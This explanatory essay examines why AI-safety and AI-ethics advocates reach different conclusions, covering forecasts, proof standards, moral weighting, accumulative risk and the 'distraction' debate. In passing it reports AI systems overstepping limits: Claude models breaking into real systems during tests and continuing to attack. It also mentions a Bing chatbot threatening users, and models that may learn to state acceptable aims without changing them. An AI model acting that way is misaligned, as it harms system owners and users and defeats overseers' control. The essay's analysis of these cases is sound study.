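The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and it classes hiring software as high-risk regardless of how much compute was used to build it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission could use these powers to keep a particular model from European customers, but the Act sets no ceiling on training compute.

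In February 2026 Anthropic complained that safety had won little support from the US federal government. But in June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials had shown that they could halt a model's release within days, but they had published no rule for when they would do so.

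## Why do the two sides draw different conclusions from the same evidence?

Two people can accept the same experiments and still want different policies. They may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much proof to require before acting, whose losses matter most, whether anyone can reduce the danger, and whether responsibility lies with an AI system or with the company that built it. Bristow and colleagues think one root difference between AI safety and AI ethics is arguably how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control. That judgment affects how urgent people consider the problem, how they would divide funding, and even whether they believe the other side is arguing in good faith.

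### How likely is a catastrophe?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Individual estimates can vary enormously around a median, and the institute had already tried to find out where such disagreement comes from.

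*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) describes an "adversarial collaboration" from April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out what would change their minds. The participants were 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

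The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their views closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could act on their own and resist being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a gap of about 23 percentage points by just over one point.

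The sceptics and the worried group were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and whether it would kill everyone. They also started from different historical precedents, and no experiment can show which is the right one. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas the worried group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

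Past accuracy doesn't show which side is right either. In a larger tournament in 2022, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Even if one group had done clearly better, its forecasts for 2100 might not have been more reliable.

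Events may persuade people more than arguments do. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the collaboration, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) likewise found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026.

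#### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the sources of disagreement in what people say in public. It uses the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives. Two language models separately broke down each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, stated or unstated. A third model combined the results. Each premise was labelled as a claim about current facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. Two people checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

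The team then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In 7,477 pairs, the models found at least one premise on which the speakers contradicted each other. Some contradictions would disappear if the speakers settled another, so the team focused on the "root" disagreements that would not. The table compares each kind of premise's share of these root disagreements with the share expected if people disagreed about each kind in proportion to how often they used it. Definitions make up the small remainder.

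| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks that many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves, and thinks nobody would get a second chance after a failure.

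Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also traced disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes. But their own data come from a single podcast, and they compare optimists with pessimists, which only partly covers the dispute between people who put extinction first and people who put present harms first. A critic who thinks AI is already doing terrible damage but will not kill everyone would probably count as an optimist about existential risk. They also look for contradictions, and two people can set different priorities without contradicting each other. Both may believe that extinction would be a disaster and that racist hiring software is wrong, yet disagree about which to tackle first.

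The adversarial collaboration has the same gap, because the institute chose participants for their views on catastrophe, not on discrimination or pollution. So values may matter more in the wider dispute than either study suggests. The podcast provides slight evidence of this, since speakers arguing about AI companions often disagreed about what counts as a good relationship, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

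### How much proof should people ask for?

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could end the species.

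By that standard, even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times too high. Some sceptics would agree that action is needed. One of them wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. The gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore matter less than it seems for deciding whether to act, though it still matters for deciding how much to give up.

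Price also thinks the two sides should face different burdens of proof. Criminal courts demand more from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so serious. He argues that setting aside warnings of extinction likewise requires a much stronger case than taking them seriously. He criticises *Nature*'s editors for telling people in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday, because he thinks they could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

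Nobody has a reliable probability to compare with the aviation figure, but Price responds that decision-makers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. They were right, even without large statistical trials, but they had designed the part and knew the next morning's forecast. People who warn about superintelligence are predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built, and Price accepts that their connection to the danger is less direct.

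#### The case against a single number

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not chance. This is a better reason to distrust estimates of extinction risk than the idea that extinction sounds far-fetched. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6, and quoting a single number would hide how little you know. Far more is unknown about AI, so a realistic range could run from almost zero to alarmingly high, and the number a person picks from it may depend more on the person than on AI.

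A very low bar also admits many imagined disasters, including ones that precautions might cause. For example, a treaty against superintelligence could provoke a war or leave one government with unchecked power. Price answers the worry that his principle could forbid almost anything by saying that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. But the critics distrust those estimates, so his answer will not persuade them.

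Their argument is a strong reason not to treat 10% or 20% as a measurement, but a much weaker reason to do nothing, because not knowing how large the risk is doesn't justify betting that it is small.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar offers a way to look ahead without estimating an overall probability. He describes embarrassing forecasts that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets and that AI-generated text would wreck democracy. Both gave too little weight to how people and institutions respond. But he also credits forecasting with one of AI ethics' successes. Researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning would lead to discrimination, and he believes the harm has been smaller than they feared partly because of those warnings. If he is right, people who put present harms first have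 also benefited from acting before the damage was plain.

Lazar recommends staying within the "technological horizon", which means asking what plausible extensions of today's systems would do in institutions much like today's. The 2026 break-ins brought reckless AI agents well within that horizon. It is harder to say whether superintelligence lies within it, though Lazar thinks that AI capable of transforming society probably does.

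#### One release or a thousand?

People can also agree on a standard of proof but apply it to different decisions. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses this problem in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Under the precautionary principle, people should avoid choices that are likely enough to cause very serious harm, but the principle does not specify whether to judge each choice individually or a whole series together.

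Suppose, as an invented example, that each new model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. A company considering one release could reasonably call that negligible. After 1,000 releases, the total would be about 1%, which hardly anyone would call negligible. A product manager is likely to think about the next release and a treaty negotiator about the whole series, so they can reach opposite conclusions from the same figure. Price's comparison with aviation has a similar weakness, because one in 10 million is a risk per flight and it is unclear whether the equivalent for AI is a model, a year or a century.

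### Whose losses count, and can anyone prevent them?

Bristow and colleagues find that AI safety research mainly expresses utilitarian values, which aim at the greatest total benefit and often include future generations. AI ethics is closer to egalitarian or prioritarian values. Prioritarians think a given benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters. A funder can afford one of two programmes. The first would reduce present harms and save 20,000 life-years, the same as giving 500 people another 40 years each. The second would make an AI catastrophe slightly less likely. The catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, who would each lose 40 years, for a total of 320 billion life-years. The two programmes do equal good if the second reduces the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 16 million, which is 20,000 divided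 by 320 billion.

| How the funder counts losses | Break-even cut in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every life-year counts equally | About 6 in 100 million |
| Present victims count ten times as much | About 6 in 10 million |
| Future people make the catastrophe 100 times worse | About 6 in 10 billion |
| Both adjustments | About 6 in 1 billion |

Even if present victims count ten times as much, which is a very strong preference, the break-even figure still looks tiny. That weighting may be too generous to the first programme, because many of the world's worst-off people would also die in the catastrophe. Counting future people has an even larger effect in this example, but the second programme needs only a tiny reduction in risk without them, so caring about extinction does not require special concern for distant generations.

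The result also doesn't depend much on whose probability is right. To break even, the second programme has to remove about one part in 3 million of the risk if the risk is 20%, as the worried group estimated, or one part in 19,000 if it is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimated. Either reduction looks easy to achieve, but it is hard to see how the funder would know that it had happened.

Aviation regulators can detect risks of 1 in 10 million because they have more than 36 million flights a year to learn from. Human history happens only once, so no one will ever be able to detect from data a change of 6 in 100 million in its chance of ending. The funder cannot even be certain whether a safety programme lowers or raises that chance, because the programme might help a company release models sooner, give people false confidence or produce methods that make models more capable. Anthropic's critics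 make similar complaints about the whole company.

Suppose the second programme would change the risk by one in a million, but the funder is unsure whether it would raise or lower it. If every life-year counts equally, the funder must be at least 53% confident that the programme lowers the risk to choose it. If present victims count ten times as much, the threshold rises to 81%. A preference for the worse-off therefore matters a great deal when people are unsure that safety work helps, and very little when they are sure.

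A defender of the second programme could reply that nobody needs to measure its effect separately. Suppose 1,000 such programmes together would lower the risk by one percentage point. On average, each would lower it by 1 in 100,000, which is 160 times the break-even figure with equal weights. The dispute would then be about whether safety work as a whole noticeably reduces the danger, which is a more manageable question. The experiments in which AI agents reduced deception in small models are some evidence that it can. But each step in the argument from a better test score on a small model to a lower chance of catastrophe is open to doubt.

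The first programme, a campaign against biased hiring software, might also achieve nothing, but the funder can count who got interviews before and after, and stop paying if nothing changed. Some people would also reject the calculation itself. They think a person whom a company is wronging now has a claim against that company, and that a tiny chance of helping billions of others does not cancel it. Multiplying present victims by ten does not capture their objection, which is that the two kinds of loss should not be added together at all.

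### Is the system or the company the agent?

According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI ethics tend to think that developers have a great deal of control over how their technology affects society and should answer for it. People in AI safety are more likely to think that competition and geopolitics limit developers, and to doubt that developers can solve the technical problems. Bristow and colleagues notice that this is slightly odd, because the people who work on the social problems have more faith in what developers could do, even though those problems are harder to fix.

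People who worry about what an AI system might do recommend research into its aims, tests of its behaviour and ways to shut it down. People who see only a company selling a product recommend disclosure, liability and perhaps making the company smaller. Talk of "rogue AI" irritates the second group because it sounds like an excuse for the company.

But a system's behaviour still needs explaining when a company is held responsible for it, and knowing why a model behaved badly does not excuse the company that released it. Similarly, a dog's owner has to pay when the dog bites somebody, but it is still useful to know which dogs bite and why.

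### How each side reads three findings

Covert dialect bias persists in larger models, which one side can treat as a warning about training methods and the other as a complaint about a product. Someone who fears extinction may notice that human feedback made models speak more kindly about Black people but left the covert prejudice in place, and may worry that feedback could also teach a model to describe its aims acceptably without changing them. Someone who puts present harms first is concerned that employers may already be using such models. Employers can audit hiring software or stop using it without any theory of hidden aims.

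The comparison with hidden aims would be weaker if a training method removed the covert bias and the improvement held up on tests the developers had never seen. The case for urgent action on hiring would be weaker if audits of real employers showed that dialect rarely affected who got an interview. Most of the dialect experiments use short, isolated texts, so such audits could also show that the problem is worse than the experiments indicate.

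When Claude models broke into real systems during tests, people disagreed more about the cause than about what happened. Those focused on safety blamed the models' reckless reasoning and argued that a more capable model with the same fault could do far more damage. Those focused on accountability blamed a company for setting up the test carelessly and choosing a version that hadn't been trained to respect limits. They saw this as negligence, which the law has long dealt with.

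These readings are compatible, since the faulty set-up explains how the models got out but not why they kept attacking. METR's independent investigation could help show how much each cause contributed. Ordinary rules for careful engineering may be enough if models stop behaving this way once companies isolate tests properly and restore the missing training, but if the behaviour continues, the problem goes beyond one company's carelessness. The separate British case already counts slightly against a purely organisational explanation, because the testers there deliberately gave the model internet access.

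Both sides can find something to dislike in the small exponents of scaling laws, which make each further reduction in loss very expensive. Critics of the industry conclude that companies will use ever more electricity and money for small improvements, and that only a few firms will be able to afford to compete. People who fear extinction can accept all of that and still be frightened, because the improvement, though slow, is predictable, and investors have kept paying for it. Some of them may even welcome the expense, since huge data centres are easier for inspectors to find.

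If language models' useful abilities stopped improving for a long time despite much more compute in pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, that would reassure people who expect scale to make these models dangerous, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who think another method could still produce dangerous AI. The environmental objection would weaken if new data centres ran on clean electricity. The objection that scaling concentrates power in large organisations would remain until smaller ones could also build competitive models.

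### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and existential risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. They borrow the term "risk factor" from Toby Ord. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation by itself but could lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons.

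They trace several such routes, none of which requires superintelligence. Algorithms that promote whatever holds people's attention can spread falsehoods about vaccines, leaving the public less able to deal with a deadly pandemic. Rivalry over AI can raise tension between nuclear powers and tempt developers to neglect safety. Cheap surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power forever, which is an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if humanity survives.

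Some of these routes are better supported than others. The climate route relies partly on the same inflated estimate of training emissions that *Stochastic Parrots* used. Lazar's examples of predictions about online manipulation that turned out to be exaggerated count against the information route.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how present harms could cause collapse. It calls the risk of a sudden takeover "decisive". In "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. A disturbance spreads through connected systems and grows through feedback until it pushes the whole past a threshold. For instance, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy at each turn.

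Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Each problem might be manageable alone, but together they leave society too fragile to recover from the next crisis.

Vredenburgh compares accumulative AI risk to a financial crisis. Over decades, banks reduced the cash they kept in reserve. As long as banks that ran short could borrow from others, individual shortages did little damage, so nothing prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. An accumulative AI catastrophe might likewise come without a smaller accident first to warn people. She suggests testing the resilience of social systems in advance, as central banks now do with commercial banks. *What Social Media Teaches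 Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that harms from everyday, repeated use of AI are harder to notice and trace to a cause than a single disaster.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, describes a related danger that needs no final shock. As AI takes over work, culture and government, institutions depend less on people and slowly stop serving them. The paper points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow erosion of human values as an existential risk as early as 2002.

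#### Objections to the joined view

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises these stories for showing society slide towards disaster while hardly anyone objects. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the slide, such as protest, new laws or customers who refuse to use a product. Jedlička has good historical reason to expect resistance. By 2026, AI workers had already petitioned for regulation, residents were fighting new power plants, and California and New York had passed laws on frontier models.

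This makes a smooth decline less likely but does not make the future safe. Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Kasirzadeh's sketch of accumulative risk also allows for partial recoveries. The two writers disagree about how strong the recoveries would be, and neither offers a measurement.

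Kasirzadeh deliberately leaves open how to set the threshold at which damage becomes critical, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against her hypothesis. Experts do take parts of it seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought that if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would be terrible, but democracies have collapsed before without ending civilisation.

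Kasirzadeh's argument also faces a moral objection. If present harms matter because they might lead to catastrophe, harms that stay within a small group seem to matter less. A model that fails Wolof speakers or marks down one dialect may never threaten the global order, but the people it hurts still have a complaint. Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications, so she isn't claiming that such harms are unimportant. But anyone who uses her argument to decide what to fund could neglect the groups that AI ethics is meant to protect.

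On the joined view, the first programme in the invented example would also lower the chance of catastrophe by reducing present harms. If it lowered that chance by 1 in 100 million, it would save another 3,200 life-years on average, or 16% more. The funder would find this extra benefit just as hard to verify as the benefits of the second programme.

The joined view also implies that a limit on scaling would leave some of the danger in place. Accumulative risk comes from using AI throughout an interconnected society, and today's models may be capable enough to create it. Vredenburgh therefore argues that the danger would remain even if the technology plateaued. A treaty that stopped all larger training runs would still leave companies free to put existing models into banks, police forces and power grids.

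## Does concern about extinction take attention from present harms?

The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it. It has three premises:

1. People and institutions have limited attention, money and time for AI's problems.
2. Warnings about extinction use up some of it.
3. Without those warnings, much of that share would have gone to present harms.

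If all three are true, the warnings reduce the attention paid to present harms. Hardly anyone disputes the first two. The third is much less certain, because the warnings might instead draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or frighten people into looking harder at everything AI does. Richards and colleagues, whose *Noema* essay doubts that AI will take over, feared that the warnings would draw attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

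Even if warnings about extinction do take attention from present harms, that would not show that the warnings are a mistake. If extinction were likely, diverting some attention could be the right decision. The argument that the warnings are a distraction is therefore most persuasive to people who already think extinction is unlikely.

Critics also disagree about what is lost, and each version needs its own evidence.

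| Version | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias or job losses |
| Research effort | Researchers leave work on present harms, or never start it |
| Funding | Donors or governments cut grants for present harms to pay for work on catastrophe |
| Lawmaking | Legislators drop or delay rules on present harms while they deal with future systems |
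| Companies' motives | Companies raise the alarm to avoid scrutiny of what they already sell |

One version of the argument is about people's motives for warning of extinction, and the others are about the warnings' effects. A company could try to distract the public and fail, or give a sincere warning that distracts people anyway.

### From one sentence in 2023 to the autumn of 2026

Timnit Gebru made the argument about research and funding as early as 2022, when she complained in *WIRED* that effective altruism was shaping the research agenda in AI. The movement's wealthy donors had paid for much of the early work on extinction. The same year, Kelsey Piper wrote in *Vox* that the people trying to prevent AI's dangers were deeply divided into two factions.

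The dispute reached a much larger audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention discrimination, working conditions or any other present harm from AI.

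Critics responded within weeks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes several of their objections. Gebru called the talk of extinction a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. *Nature*'s editors argued that such talk encouraged nations to race and let a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also wanted present problems to get full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

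Warnings from inside the industry revived the debate in September 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026). Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) reports that President Trump and leading technology executives, including Dario Amodei, signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September.

Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) summarises an interview Gebru gave two days later. She said technology leaders were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing faulty and unreliable ones. In her view, they were lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules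 meant to restrain it.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder complaint in November. He told Axios that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse but that the subject was "stealing all the attention" (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He wanted policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and more discussion of AI's benefits, such as its potential to tutor any student or improve health care.

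Gebru and Mollick would therefore want the attention now given to extinction to go to different things. In August, Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) reported Gebru's concern that AI entrenches bias and inequality. A government programme to put AI tutors in every school might delight Mollick and alarm Gebru. So even if talk of extinction stopped, the attention might not go to the groups that AI serves badly.

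### Do companies gain by frightening people?

In the podcast *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, published by Duran (2026), Gebru gave her view of the companies' motives. She hears in the warnings a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the recent alarm to defence contracts and to plans by OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares on the stock market, but then said they were using the same alarm as an excuse not to sell shares. Because her explanation covers both selling and not selling, neither decision is much evidence for it.

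Others share some of her suspicion. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

Swoboda and colleagues reply that powerful industries usually play down the risks of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. They think exaggerating the danger would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it would probably make politicians and the public demand more regulation. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because an AI company may impress investors by calling its product dangerously powerful, while a cigarette company would gain nothing by doing so.

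Their point about regulation has held up better. In mid-September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that pressure for new rules was growing and that Trump had lashed out at Anthropic while resisting calls for a slowdown. The warnings had therefore brought Anthropic political trouble. Gebru could reply that the standards the executives signed two weeks later were voluntary, as she would expect from companies that want to police themselves.

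Dismissing the danger can be profitable too. Clegg worked for a company that develops large models and would have had to obey any rules on them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, likewise criticised the attention that a 2023 summit in Britain gave to extinction. The jobs of Clegg, Gomez and Amodei don't show that any of them was wrong.

### What the statement's organisers replied

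In August 2023 Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, volunteers who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, answered the critics in *TIME*. They pointed out that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry, including more than 100 professors of AI (Brauner and Chan 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). This is a good reply to the claim that the statement was a marketing scheme, but a weaker one to the claim that it helped companies, since journalists may pay more attention to a few famous executives than to 100 professors.

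Their main reply was that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. For example, a US system for allocating health care was supposed to identify the patients in greatest need, but it used the cost of past care as a proxy for need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the system underestimated their needs.

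The other common cause is competition without enough accountability. Brauner and Chan cite Microsoft's rushed release of a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users. They also describe how the Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused families of fraud, pushing tens of thousands of them into poverty. They recommend independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power and data, and more public funding for research outside industry.

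But problems with the same cause don't always have the same remedy. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the bias in the health-care system in 2019, found that changing what the system predicted reduced the bias by 84%. That change required no theory of how to control superintelligence, and it would not help anyone contain a model that hacks into outside computers. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Their argument is strongest for audits, which can look for both kinds of failure, and weakest for decisions about which research to fund.

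### Do readers become less concerned about present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the version of this claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

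The researchers divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate dangers and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

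Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it, a measure the researchers call capability. The researchers decided that this question mixed up probability with importance, so in the second experiment participants separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third experiment, participants answered all three questions.

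The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few would probably look significant by chance, so the last column gives P values adjusted for multiple testing. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

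| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
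| Capability, immediate risks | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential risks more seriously, although only two of the three results are significant after adjustment. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, the ratings for those risks should have fallen. Six of the table's seven rows on immediate risks show a rise instead, though most of the rises are small enough to be due to chance.

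The exception is the second experiment, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, about a twentieth of the scale's range. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but this does not show that there was no effect. The best reason to doubt the effect is that it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

The third experiment's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42, but a small distraction effect remains possible. The results of the second and third experiments also differ by more than chance would usually produce. This could be because half the participants in the second experiment were British, or because participants in the second each rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of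 risk, while those in the third rated all of them.

Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. Some may have been reporting a general feeling of worry, or imagining something less drastic.

The experiments are still good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because participants gave their ratings after reading only five headlines. The comparison group also read nothing about AI, so the experiments did not measure the effect of replacing a story about hiring software with one about extinction, as an editor might.

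#### Why readers are a poor guide to funders and legislators

A survey respondent can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a foundation has a limited budget to divide among applicants. Suppose a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and devotes four to catastrophe. That leaves six for everything else, even if every member is more worried about discrimination than before. Whether this takes attention from present harms depends on how the committee would otherwise have used those four hearings.

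The experiments' results are relevant because public opinion can influence funders and legislators. But funders and legislators also respond to pressures the experiments left out, such as lobbying, donors' wishes and rivalry with other countries. To find out whether institutions have neglected present harms, researchers therefore have to look at what those institutions did.

### What happened to money and laws?

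Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, split the argument about institutions into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. For each, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would harm work on present problems.

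They accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also found companies responding to present problems. In February 2024, for instance, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

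The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concedes that some trade-offs may exist. For example, a person worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper does not come from neutral observers. But readers can inspect its reasoning and easily check its examples.

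#### Five indicators from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a late 2023 analysis of five indicators: policy, web searches, Twitter followers, funding and the history of environmentalism.

The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. At the British summit the following month, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. This is some evidence that these subjects crowded out others, although an international meeting may reasonably concentrate on global dangers.

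Web searches showed no general decline in interest in present harms. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations. Interest in copyright fell by the same amount, but most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI. These estimates assume that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, and that assumption is unlikely to hold when so much news about AI was appearing at once. Prominent critics of AI's present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

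The funding evidence is more concrete. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League a grant of about $440,000 a year, up from $114,000 a year for a 2021 grant. Gebru's institute received $550,000 a year, up from $333,000. These grants rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but foundations may take months to decide on grants, so three months after the statement was too early to see a gradual shift.

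The comparison with environmentalism is the weakest of the five. Rich countries reduced air pollution even as concern about climate change grew, but they might have reduced it faster without that concern.

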